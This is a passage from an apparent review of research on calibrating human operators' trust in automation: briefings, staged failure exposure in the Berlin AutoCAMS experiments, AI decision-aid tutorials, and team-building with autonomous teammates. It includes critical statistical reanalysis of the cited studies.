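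Knocton and colleagues treat the informed group's steadier threshold as a benefit, but this is debatable. All the thresholds were well above zero, meaning that participants were reluctant to report mines. Designers make mine-detection systems prone to false alarms because a missed mine can be disastrous. The uninformed participants reported more mines at the high setting, as this design is meant to encourage, but the briefing largely prevented that shift in the informed group. Trainers who tell operators about false alarms should therefore also explain why the designers accepted so many.

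The informed group trusted the system more than the uninformed group did (p = .040), even though the briefing made the system sound worse than it was. The published script gives the false alarm rate at the high setting as 24 per cent of trials. That was the rate among images without a mine, and the rate across all trials was only 12 per cent. The script also describes the system as detecting fewer mines at the high setting, when it actually detected more. This may be a mistake in the printed text, but if the researchers read it out as printed, they gave participants the wrong idea of what the setting was for.

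Telling people about a system's flaws has raised trust elsewhere too. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, describe an experiment by Khastgir and colleagues on self-driving vehicles. Knowing what a vehicle could and couldn't do increased trust in both a highly capable vehicle and a less capable one, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. Perhaps people forgive a failure more easily when they expected it, which would fit the older finding that small unpredictable faults damage trust more than large constant ones. A trainer shouldn't expect a briefing about limitations to lower trust scores, or treat a rise as a sign that the briefing failed, since accidents were a better guide to its effect in Khastgir's experiment.

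The kind of information also matters. Kraus and colleagues told participants about both an automated vehicle's reliability and its reputation, and this affected their trust. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust that comes from reputation unwarranted, because reputation doesn't make a system work better. In the Kraus study, the effect of the information also depended on how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. A standard briefing gives everyone the same text, so some operators may take much less from it than others.

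### Which part of the system to doubt

Many operators supervise several automated devices at once, and one bad device can make them trust the rest less. Keller and Rice named this the pull-down effect in 2010. It comes from what they call system-wide trust, in which the operator forms a single judgement of the whole set. With component-specific trust, she judges each device on its own record, a quality Lee and See call specificity. If one of four temperature sensors in the dairy is faulty and the operator starts to doubt all four, she will waste time on the three good ones and may still trust the faulty one too much.

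Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reports a George Mason University experiment that tried to correct this by telling people how accurate the automation was. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones flying to targets. At each target, software labelled the vehicle in a photograph as friend or enemy. The student could look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. The last three drones were always right. The first was always right for some students and right 70 per cent of the time for the others. In each condition, an informed group learned every drone's accuracy before starting, and an uninformed group did not.

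Among students who had the inaccurate drone, the uninformed group trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. The informed group rated the inaccurate drone as less trustworthy than the others, but their answers were only slightly more accurate than the uninformed group's. Shaw concludes that their more specific trust did not translate into better performance. In Bauhs and Cooke's study, giving people information about an expert system had also done little to change their behaviour.

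The task may have left little room for improvement. If the four drones visited equal numbers of targets, a student who accepted every label without looking would have been right 92.5 per cent of the time. The information could help only with the other 7.5 per cent, and only if she could recognise the vehicle in 2.5 seconds. But it could have saved her a lot of effort. Checking only the first drone's photographs would have covered every wrong label, whereas the same number of checks spread evenly over the four drones would have covered about a quarter of them.

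A larger problem with the design is that informed students also received feedback after each response, while uninformed students received none. Feedback alone could have shown them which drone was making the mistakes, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the briefing. Doing so would have required two more groups, one with only the briefing and one with only the feedback. In the mine-detection study, a briefing without feedback did change trust, so the drone briefing may have contributed something, but the tasks are too different to say how much.

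Earlier research gives some reason for caution about both. When Rice and colleagues gave participants accuracy information and feedback in simpler tasks, the participants' overall accuracy improved, but system-wide trust remained the dominant strategy. Shaw likewise warns that even perfect knowledge of how a system performs may not eliminate system-wide trust.

None of this evidence comes from people doing their own jobs. Wischnewski and colleagues found 96 papers, up to November 2022, on attempts to match trust to a system's abilities through briefings or other means. None reported a field study, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. A plant operator can use years of experience to interpret a stated error rate, but may also have firm opinions that a page of text won't change.

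### Tutorials for AI decision aids

New users of AI decision aids often get the same sort of information in a tutorial, along with examples of the model's predictions. More information doesn't always help them. In an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw more of a model's inner workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

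*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested tutorials on 418 people in Britain in October 2025, with no medical training required. They judged 15 predictions from a model that estimates whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the result. Everyone first learned the system's overall accuracy and a rule of thumb for recognising melanoma.

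The researchers then tested five versions of the tutorial. One group saw no example predictions. Three other groups saw examples in which the model was confident, examples in which it was unconfident, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and was also shown that slightly rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of a photograph could greatly alter the prediction, even though the lesion was the same. This last version is the most useful for a user who wants to know when to be careful, because it describes conditions she may be able to see in the photograph.

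Participants rated how far they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the model's performance. Confident and unconfident examples had indistinguishable effects. The fragility demonstration, compared with the tutorial without examples, made a significant difference to trust on three of the six measures and to estimated accuracy on four, after adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as their general tendency to trust AI. The difference disappeared on a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Participants had registered the message about limitations, so the problem was that what they had learned carried over only weakly to how they rated the predictions.

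The choice of tutorial explained about 3 per cent of the variation in how well participants' ratings of individual predictions matched the model's performance. The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained more than 30 per cent, and the researchers infer that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. Some of this effect is probably an artefact. A participant who rated every prediction at 70 per cent, without noticing any difference in quality, would look better calibrated on a set that was 70 per cent accurate than on one that was 50 per cent accurate. The set of cases explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, before any comparison with performance.

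Participants never had to decide whether to follow a prediction, so neither P(follow | right) nor P(follow | wrong) can be calculated from the study. The tutorial may have taught some of them to reject a melanoma score for a blurred photograph, or it may only have changed where they put the slider.

The study also has some bearing on AI literacy lessons, which teach how AI works in general rather than how one system behaves. Before the tutorial, participants took a short test of their knowledge of AI. Their scores did not reliably predict how much they trusted the system or how well calibrated their trust was, whereas their general tendency to trust AI often did. This suggests that knowledge of AI is not enough to calibrate trust. But the test had only five questions and poor internal consistency (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so the study might have missed a real effect. A trial that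 randomly assigned people to a literacy lesson would provide much stronger evidence.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. The researchers conclude that even experience with an AI system may not always calibrate trust, at least in a short session. However, participants could see that a prediction looked doubtful but were never told the correct diagnosis, so they had little chance to learn from the model's failures.

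## Exposing operators to automation failures during training

The people who judged the melanoma predictions never found out which ones were wrong. In failure exposure, trainers make sure trainees know when the automation has failed. They usually have to stage the failures, because reliable automation seldom fails. If an aid misses one fault in a thousand, a trainee who practises on 100 faults has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a miss.

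Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the effect of exposing people to automation failures in a series of experiments. They warned every participant that the aid could fail, but let only some experience a failure before the test. The comparison therefore shows how much experiencing a failure adds to the effect of a warning.

### The Berlin procedure

Participants supervised AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set limits. They normally run by themselves, but occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor fails. A diagnostic aid then turns on an alarm, displays the likely fault and recommends a response. The participant controls the faulty subsystem by hand and orders a repair, which takes a minute and works only if the diagnosis was right.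 The job resembles our dairy operator's. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) describes one version of the training, which took two four-hour sessions on different days. On the first day, participants learned to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, the researchers introduced the aid, explained that it could fail and told participants to cross-check it. Participants then practised with it for three 20-minute units, in which ten faults occurred. For half the participants, the warned group, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten faults. For the exposed group, it gave no alarm for two. The researchers had the exposed group write down every fault they noticed and told them after each unit how well they had done, so that they would know about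 the aid's misses.

The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, which let the researchers observe how people behaved while it worked. It then missed fault 10, handled faults 11 and 12, missed fault 13 and misdiagnosed fault 14.

The simulation hides its gauges and graphs until the participant clicks on one, which then stays visible for ten seconds. The log of clicks therefore shows what each participant looked at before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis and calculated a verification score:

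$$V = \frac{\text{needed readings that the participant opened}}{\text{all readings needed to verify the diagnosis}}$$

A participant who opens three of the four readings needed to verify a diagnosis scores 0.75. Opening other gauges doesn't raise her score. Scores range from 0, when she accepts the diagnosis unchecked, to 1, when she checks it completely. Unlike an error count, researchers can calculate this score each time the aid is right, so they don't have to wait for rare failures to see who has stopped checking.

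The score depends on which readings count as needed. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) separated useful readings from strictly necessary ones. In their version, the simplest faults required two readings, most others required three or four, and the most complex required two plus two trial adjustments to the system to rule out a similar fault. Over two hours with a reliable aid, participants opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. They were becoming complacent if all the useful readings count as needed, but learning to check efficiently if only the necessary ones do.

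### False diagnoses and missed faults

The Berlin group published two training experiments in 2008, each exposing trainees to a different kind of failure. In one, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people and gave some of them wrong diagnoses during practice. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been warned. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

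Manzey and colleagues report that five of the 24 participants (21 per cent) followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between them could have been statistically significant only if all five errors had been in one group. The experiment was therefore too small to show much about errors, though it is good evidence that exposure increases checking.

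In an exploratory analysis that the same three researchers presented in 2006, trainees who had experienced false diagnoses checked more when the aid displayed a diagnosis, but looked at the gauges no more often when it displayed none. Apparently, they had learned that a diagnosis could be wrong, but not that the aid could miss a fault.

The missed-fault experiment described above also tested this. Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed the instructions. They measured monitoring by counting how many readings the remaining 23 opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault, when nothing was wrong.

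| | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute in fault-free periods | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission error at the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The group exposed to automation failures monitored about a third more, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. It was also far more likely to notice the first fault the aid missed. An omission error here meant failing to respond before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range.

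These percentages leave out some participants, and the article doesn't explain why. In the exposed group, 18.2 per cent is two people out of 11, which leaves 12 in the warned group. But 80 per cent of 12 is not a whole number; the figure fits eight people out of ten, and 22.2 per cent fits two out of nine. Even if the two people missing from the warned group had caught the first fault the automation missed, that group would have made eight errors among 12 people, against two among 11 in the exposed group, so the finding doesn't depend on them.

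Exposure to missed faults did not help participants reject wrong diagnoses. By fault 14, every participant had experienced two missed faults in the test, and the exposed participants had experienced four in all. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for fault 14, about 74 per cent of all participants still followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had also checked diagnoses equally thoroughly, opening about 60 per cent of the relevant readings on average.

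The benefit was therefore specific to the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues point out that this differs from Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads between a system's functions. It also differs from the system-wide trust of the uninformed students in Shaw's drone experiment. The Berlin trainees may have distinguished between the functions because the feedback made clear what had gone wrong. Bahner and colleagues interpret the result as a difference in trust between functions, but they measured only behaviour. The exposed participants may just have developed a habit of looking at the gauges during quiet periods.

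Skitka's short lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, while exposure to missed faults did the reverse. Staged failures can evidently change how people monitor an aid that gives no alert, which the short lesson did not. The comparison is rough, though, because the Berlin participants had hours of practice. The exposed group also appears to have been the only one that recorded faults and received feedback on its records, so some of the benefit may have come from those exercises rather than the failures.

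The warned group's omission errors fell from 80 per cent at the first missed fault to 22.2 per cent at the second, nearly matching the exposed group. These participants had learned almost as much from a single failure during the test as the others had from two failures and three rounds of feedback, though with so few people this is a rough judgement. Operators who don't learn in training may learn from the first failure on the job, so trainers should value exposure for the protection it gives during that failure. It might save our dairy operator one batch of milk, or prevent a pilot from crashing.

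Other researchers also found that performance was worse at the first failure in a similar process-control task. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, participants dealt with several routine faults before a diagnostic aid failed, and their diagnosis and fault management were significantly worse at that first failure.

### First and second failures

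The Berlin group later tested the effect of one failure directly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the experiment in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 article gives a fuller account. The researchers trained 88 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 22. The aid gave two groups a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and worked correctly at first for the other two. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one, which was the second failure for half of the students and the first for the rest. The early failure was not part of training, but it served the same purpose. A student who accepted the wrong diagnosis would find out, because the alarm stayed red after the repair.

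| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Commission errors, no earlier failure | Commission errors, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20.5 per cent of the students without an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had already experienced one. This is the clearest evidence in the series that exposure to false diagnoses reduces commission errors, although it is based on 11 errors in total. The length of the run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected more errors after a longer run.

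The students also rated their trust in the aid before each half-hour block and at the end. In the group that started with a failure and then received 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply, recovered slowly, and never reached the level of the group that had started with a working aid. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15.

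They explain the imbalance with two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis raises trust, so the operator checks less. Because the aid is reliable, nothing bad happens, which encourages her to check even less. In the other, a failure lowers trust and makes her check more. The second loop is much stronger, so one failure can offset many successes.

This need not be an overreaction. Suppose an operator thinks it equally likely that the aid is right 99 per cent of the time or 90 per cent of the time. A failure is ten times as likely from the worse aid, so a single failure shifts the odds towards it by a factor of ten. A success is only 1.1 times as likely from the better aid. The number of successes n that would cancel one failure is therefore given by

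$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{n} = \frac{0.10}{0.01}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.1} \approx 24$$

The number of successes needed to offset one failure depends on the two accuracies the operator thinks the aid might have. If they were 95 and 80 per cent, about eight successes would be enough. But whenever an aid is usually right, a failure is stronger evidence of its quality than a success, and a sensible operator will give it more weight.

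Students who had started with a failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings over the two hours, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not, and the gap did not appear to narrow as trust recovered. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. If so, trainers who used trust ratings to decide when operators needed another staged failure would schedule it too early. However, both groups opened nearly all the necessary readings, so a decline in checking would have been hard to detect.

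People don't always respond to failures this way. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency (2021)* describes experiments by Riley in which students could let automation decide whether a character was a letter or a number. The automation was right 50 or 90 per cent of the time, and the proportion of students who used it did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing. The students' use of the automation was already low, at 35 per cent under normal conditions, so failures had less room to reduce it. The students also had to either use the automation or do without it, whereas the Berlin participants could keep using the aid and check it more. Exposure may work better when trainees can act usefully on their doubts, such as by checking the automation.

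### More checking or better discrimination

More checking would be of little use if it only made operators reject more of the automation's advice, whether right or wrong, as Training A did in the earlier worked example. Manzey and colleagues don't report how many correct diagnoses each group accepted, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. Suppose students with and without an earlier failure both accepted 98 per cent of correct diagnoses. Then d′ would be about 2.9 for students without an earlier failure, who followed 20.5 per cent of wrong diagnoses, and about 3.7 for students with one, who followed 4.5 per cent. For d′ to be the same in both groups, the students with an earlier failure would have had to reject about 12 per cent of correct diagnoses. That is unlikely, because in this task the gauges always contradicted a wrong diagnosis and a complete check would support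 a correct one.

Exposure therefore probably improved discrimination, but only by getting people to look at the gauges. There is no sign that it taught them to recognise doubtful diagnoses before checking. The early failure was a single event, so nobody could have learned from it the conditions in which the aid tends to fail. A student who then checked every diagnosis was responding reasonably, but had not learned what Cohen wanted training to teach.

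Checking the gauges did not always stop students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. In the other experiment in the 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students an aid that worked correctly until it produced one wrong diagnosis. They had warned the students to check, but 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Of 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The students who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual.

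The researchers suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, so in the 88-person experiment they stopped the simulation after the final failure and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked completely. The other five had checked completely, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow was much lower. They may have paid no attention to the reading, as the researchers think, or read it correctly and then misremembered it to match the diagnosis they had accepted.

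How much work the extra checking adds depends on the function. Verifying diagnoses more thoroughly added little. For faults with four necessary readings, the difference between 92.0 and 97.4 per cent is about one extra reading in every five faults, and the researchers found no significant difference in how long participants took to accept or reject a diagnosis. Guarding against missed faults added more work. The group exposed to missed faults opened 4.6 more readings a minute while nothing was wrong, or about 460 over a 100-minute session if they kept it up. We don't know whether participants did worse on the secondary tasks, because none of the three published reports of these exposure experiments covers this. On a real shift, the dairy operator would take the time for extra checks from her other two lines.

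People also check less thoroughly when checking takes more effort. In the 42-person experiment, students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, but completed only 91.1 per cent of the steps when verification also required adjusting the system. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself skipped the most of these complex steps. Exposure to failures may therefore help least where checking is laborious, unless engineers also make the checks easier.

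### Which failures to stage, and how many

One failure changed behaviour in the 88-person experiment, and two did in the missed-fault experiment. Neither study compared different numbers of failures, so they cannot show whether three would work better than one. They do suggest that varying the failures matters more than repeating them. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include every automated function and the ways in which each can fail. For the dairy aid, this means at least one fault that triggers no alert and one wrong diagnosis. If the aid also operates the pumps, the trainer should add a case in which it takes the wrong action.

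Failures shown in training may also need to match the way the aid really fails. If a sticking flow meter can cause the aid to make a wrong diagnosis, the operator will gain more from seeing that error than from seeing one the trainer inserts at random. After several such cases, mixed with correct diagnoses made under good conditions, she could learn when checking the aid is worth her time. The Berlin experiments did not test this kind of training, which would combine exposure to failures with the explanation of causes that a briefing can give.

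Staged failures can also make operators overestimate how often the aid fails. The exposed group saw the aid miss two faults in ten, and it then missed a similar share in the test, three of 14. Nobody tested these participants with an aid that fails once in a thousand. Under the assumptions made earlier for the dairy, two errors in ten would justify checking every diagnosis. At one error in a thousand, a one-minute check wastes time unless an uncaught error would be worse than losing 1,000 minutes. It could easily be worse in aviation or a chemical plant, so a trainer there could reasonably accept too much checking. A trainer in the dairy should state the real failure rate and explain that it has been raised for practice.

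Realistic failure rates create the opposite difficulty, because an operator may work with a highly reliable system for years before it fails. The Berlin participants faced their test failures within hours of the exposure, except in one experiment that tested trainees after a week (described in a later section). They were also students, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in the laboratory may not reproduce effects that develop over months or years.

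Some students opened the right readings without registering them, so practice should require trainees to do more than open the gauges when the automation fails. Before ordering a repair, a trainee could state what each reading shows and what it would show if the diagnosis were correct. This would slow trainees down during training and has not been tested as a remedy, but it addresses the errors people made even after checking everything they needed to.

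## Trust-calibration and team-building exercises with autonomous teammates

The Berlin trainees could check each diagnosis before they acted on it. Operators have less chance to check an autonomous teammate's decisions, because it acts without waiting for approval. Suppose the dairy replaces the diagnostic aid with a software agent that runs the pasteuriser. The agent sets the flow and temperature, asks the operator for gauge readings and messages her when a batch is ready. Her trust now affects how closely she watches the agent, how much she tells it, and whether she keeps working with it after it ruins a batch.

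Her supervisor could prepare her in two opposite ways. He could lower her expectations by warning her that the agent sometimes misunderstands messages and letting her see this happen, so that its first real mistake doesn't shock her. Or he could first strengthen her working relationship with the agent by having the two of them agree on goals and divide the work, in the hope that she will be more patient with a partner than with a piece of equipment.

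### Goodwill and expectations

The theory that de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) set out in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* has room for both approaches. They use "robot" loosely, to include software agents. Their main concept is relationship equity, the goodwill that two partners build up or use up as they work together. They took the idea partly from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, in which researchers count positive and negative expressions and plot the running total:

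$$G_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (p_i - n_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $n_i$ are the positive and negative acts in exchange $i$. Couples who keep positive acts above negative ones tend to do better, and some studies have found the same in work teams.

De Visser and colleagues suggest treating relationship equity as the area under this curve, which makes the order of events important. Suppose one agent does ten helpful things and then makes five mistakes, while another makes the five mistakes first. Both finish with a running total of 5. Adding up the totals after every act, however, gives the first agent 90 and the second −10, because an early act counts in every later total. On this measure, staged failures lower the score more when they come at the start of training, which is an argument for building the relationship first.

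In the other half of the theory, each partner predicts how trustworthy the other will be and adjusts that prediction after seeing what happens. A robot that predicted its own failure could lower its partner's expectations beforehand, which de Visser and colleagues call trust dampening. If it failed unexpectedly, it could try to repair trust afterwards with an apology or an explanation. But a robot that warns of failures that never come may lose trust it deserves.

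Dampening includes admitting low confidence, describing the system's limits and showing people what a failure looks like. De Visser and colleagues recommend it especially when people first meet a new machine, because they often expect too much of it. They argue that dampening is compatible with building goodwill early, despite the apparent conflict, because calibrated trust itself builds goodwill. Presumably, people who know what to expect have less reason to feel let down.

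A harder problem is that goodwill can lead an operator to discount evidence of an agent's failures. De Visser and colleagues expect a failure to do little damage to a relationship with plenty of equity. That is welcome if the failure was a fluke, but if the dairy operator excuses the agent's third overheated batch because they get on well, she is ignoring evidence she needs to calibrate her trust. They also predict that partners with more goodwill will make fewer formal work agreements, which are explicit rules about matters such as who checks whose work. If the task still needs those checks, dropping them is complacency. The theory assumes that the partners are sincere and mean well, but that doesn't protect the operator from a well-meaning partner's mistakes.

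De Visser and colleagues present all this as a research programme. They offer ten propositions to test, leave open how to measure trust, and say the model isn't ready to run on a computer. Most of their methods are meant for a robot to use during the work, although a trainer could use many of them beforehand.

### Warning teams about an error-prone pilot

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) used dampening as a form of training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. They recruited 60 people, mostly in their twenties, from Arizona State University and the surrounding area and formed 30 teams to fly a simulated drone. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed their pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a researcher following a script in another room. This setup, known as a Wizard of Oz study,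 let the researchers stage failures exactly when they wanted.

The team's job was to photograph targets on the ground, and its members communicated by typed messages. Only the pilot could steer. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the route and its restrictions, the pilot and photographer agreed on an altitude and airspeed that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

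An earlier experiment had suggested what to train. Johnson and colleagues compared its three most effective teams with its three least effective, and concluded that people coped with the autonomous pilot's errors when they kept trying until it understood them. They reasoned that this persistence requires calibrated trust, because a person has to notice the pilot's mistakes without giving up on it.

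Every team spent 30 minutes on interactive slides and 40 minutes on a practice mission. Ten teams received each version of the training.

| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The controls, the roles and the order in which to exchange information | The pilot followed the standard script |
| Calibration | Also: the pilot was "still in development", made mistakes and needed persistence | The pilot answered late, and a researcher told participants to resend the message because it might be malfunctioning |
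| Coordination | Also: what information each member had, with encouragement to share it | The pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60 |

The calibration training combined a warning, one mild failure and an instruction about what to do next. The control teams were also somewhat prepared, since their slides described the pilot as a program with limited language skills.

The teams then flew five 40-minute missions. Nothing went wrong in the first. In each of the other four, the researchers staged two failures. They called errors by the pilot "autonomy failures" and faults in the equipment "automation failures". An equipment fault might blank out the photographer's flight data, so someone else had to read the figures out.

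Three failures involved only the autonomous pilot. In one, it kept asking for information that the team had already sent. In another, it flew at the wrong speed and altitude for the target. The team had seven minutes to get the pilot to respond correctly and take a good photograph. In the third, a simulated cyberattack, the aircraft headed for an enemy waypoint while the pilot falsely claimed to be on course. Someone had to notice the deception and report it through an outside channel within ten minutes, since persisting with the pilot was not enough.

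After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. In the final rating, the calibration teams agreed more strongly than the control teams (p = .002) and the coordination teams (p = .049). The calibration teams' ratings had stayed about the same since the first mission, despite the failures in between.

Participants also answered eight questions about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence. The training made no significant difference to trust as measured by this longer questionnaire, either overall (p = .210) or in how it changed over time (p = .214). The degrees of freedom imply that the trust analyses covered only 28 teams, so the study could have missed a real effect. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the training changed people's general impression of trust but did little to change their view of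 the pilot's particular qualities.

The calibration teams overcame no more of the pilot's failures than the control teams did. The coordination teams overcame more than the controls (p = .024), although they trusted the pilot less than the calibration teams did. Johnson and colleagues had expected calibration training to help with the pilot's errors and coordination training to help with equipment faults. Neither kind of training had a detectable effect on how teams handled equipment faults.

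The coordination training may have worked because it gave people a habit of sharing information early. A pilot that shared information promptly during training led its human partners to do the same, and they continued after it went back to the slower script. They sent more messages per request than either of the other groups. When the pilot misunderstood something, they were already used to supplying information early. The calibration teams had been told to persist, but they had only practiced resending a late message.

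Still, the benefit was unexpected, and the experiment had only ten teams per group and three relevant failures per team, so it needs to be replicated. The coordination teams also photographed targets more efficiently than the controls (p = .007), but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the test, with 934 error degrees of freedom, appears to treat the targets photographed by one team as independent results. All the testing took place in a single seven-hour session, so the study did not test whether the effects lasted beyond that day.

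### Steadier trust and calibrated trust

The warned teams trusted the pilot more than the control teams did after the same failures, but they performed no better, so it is debatable whether their trust should count as calibrated. One argument that it should is that they expected mistakes, so they had less reason to change their minds when one came. The control teams may have been shocked into trusting the pilot less than it deserved.

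A simple model helps to separate the possibilities. Suppose that an operator's final trust T is a weighted average of what she expected, E, and the record she then saw, R:

$$T = wE + (1 - w)R$$

The five missions offered 59 possible targets, and the pilot failed four times, counting one failure that also involved the equipment. If each failure affected one target, the pilot worked properly about 93 per cent of the time. Suppose an unwarned operator expected 99 per cent reliability and a warned one expected 95, and both weigh expectation and experience equally. The unwarned operator would then end at 96 per cent and the warned one at 94. The warned operator's trust would fall less, as in the experiment, but would still end lower than the unwarned operator's.

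Changing the weights doesn't support the claim that the warned teams were better calibrated. As long as the unwarned operator starts at or above the true figure, her average can't fall below it, so a warned operator who ends higher is further from the truth. The warned teams could be better calibrated only if the control teams' trust had dropped below what the pilot's real record justified, which would mean they overreacted to what they saw in a way this model doesn't allow.

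Some participants may well have lost too much trust in the pilot after it failed. Trust also fell sharply after a single failure in the Berlin experiments, and de Visser and colleagues note that people may punish machines for errors more harshly than they punish other people. But Johnson and colleagues never asked participants how often they expected the pilot to fail, and a five-point rating can't be compared with 93 per cent, so we can't tell from the study which group judged the pilot more accurately.

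There is also no clear sign that the warning lowered expectations. Participants did not rate the pilot until after the first mission, so there is no baseline from before training, and the difference between groups that Johnson and colleagues report appears only after the fifth. Perhaps the warning made participants more forgiving of a pilot that was "still in development". Alternatively, participants whose trainer had told them to keep working with the pilot may have taken "I trusted the pilot" to mean that they had kept working with it.

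The rating is even harder to interpret because, in the last failure before the final questionnaire, the pilot sent false reports of the aircraft's position for up to ten minutes. A participant could reasonably blame the attacker and still trust the pilot's ordinary flying, but she should have trusted its position reports less, and her rating of one general statement can't show both judgements.

Resilience is a better name for the result, and de Visser and colleagues use the same word for what they expect dampening to produce. Resilience can be valuable if it keeps an operator from abandoning a good agent after one bad batch.

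But the experiment gave participants little opportunity to show this benefit. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, Verhagen distinguishes optional interdependence from required interdependence, where neither partner can do the job competently alone. The drone teams' interdependence was close to required. As Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, a participant who distrusted the pilot could only keep relying on it or give up, because nobody else could steer. We therefore can't work out how often participants followed the pilot when it was right and when it was wrong. If the navigator had been able to take the controls, a warning might have helped her decide when to do so.

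### Calling the machine a teammate

The easiest way to strengthen the relationship is to change how operators think of the machine. Shaw describes two experiments on this approach, each with 60 participants. They came from the same George Mason University project as the four-drone study, and they match the two experiments in Walliser's 2017 dissertation, *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*. Walliser, de Visser, Wiese and Shaw published the work in 2019 as *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human-Machine Teaming with Autonomous Agents*.

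Each participant worked with a partner in Strike Group Defender, a game that teaches US Navy personnel to protect ships from missiles. Half believed the partner was a person and saw a member of the research team sitting at a second computer. The other half believed it was an autonomous agent and saw a second computer running with nobody at it.

The first experiment varied only how the researchers described the partner. They told some participants that it was a teammate and that they should aim for the best team performance. They told the others to treat it as a tool they could direct or bypass. Besides labeling the partner, these instructions suggested how to play.

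People whose partner was described as a teammate gave higher ratings on six of ten scales, including trust, cohesion and shared goals, whether or not they thought the partner was human. But the description didn't tell them how to work with their partner, and they didn't perform any better. They also didn't differ significantly from other participants on team perception or role clarity. Shaw suggests that participants had too little opportunity to share information, discuss roles or collaborate.

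Later writers have sometimes overstated the effect of the description. *Two Many Cooks* (2021), a paper on teams of people and software agents in a cooking game, cites the 2019 article as evidence that treating an agent as a teammate improved team performance. According to both Shaw's account and Walliser's abstract, the description made no significant difference to performance, and the gain came in the second experiment. The confusion is understandable because an earlier conference paper by Mead, Walliser and Shaw (2017) is titled *The Perception of Teamwork With an Autonomous Agent Enhances Affect and Performance Outcomes*.

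A machine's qualities may matter more than what people call it. In *Is it me or is it us*, Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) set out to test the theoretical claim that people feel more like part of a team when an agent is more autonomous. If that is right, a supervisor who calls a simple alarm a teammate probably won't make operators feel much more like part of a team.

### Agreeing on goals and roles

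In the second George Mason experiment, participants did an exercise with their partner before defending the ships. Half did formal team building, an online task in which they set goals and clarified roles. The other half played a cooperative version of Tetris, to control for the effect of doing any friendly activity together.

The formal exercise led to higher ratings than the game on nine of the ten scales, including trust, although the evidence was stronger for some others, such as cohesion and shared goals. The exercise also led to higher scores on all three measures of performance: overall score, results and efficiency. Shaw reports which differences were significant but not the averages, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

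The report is also inconsistent about which participants scored higher. Shaw writes that those with an autonomous partner outscored those with a human one, but in the note to the table he gives the opposite order, and Walliser's abstract doesn't resolve this. The discrepancy matters for comparing the two types of partner, but less for assessing the exercise, whose effect on scores did not depend significantly on partner type.

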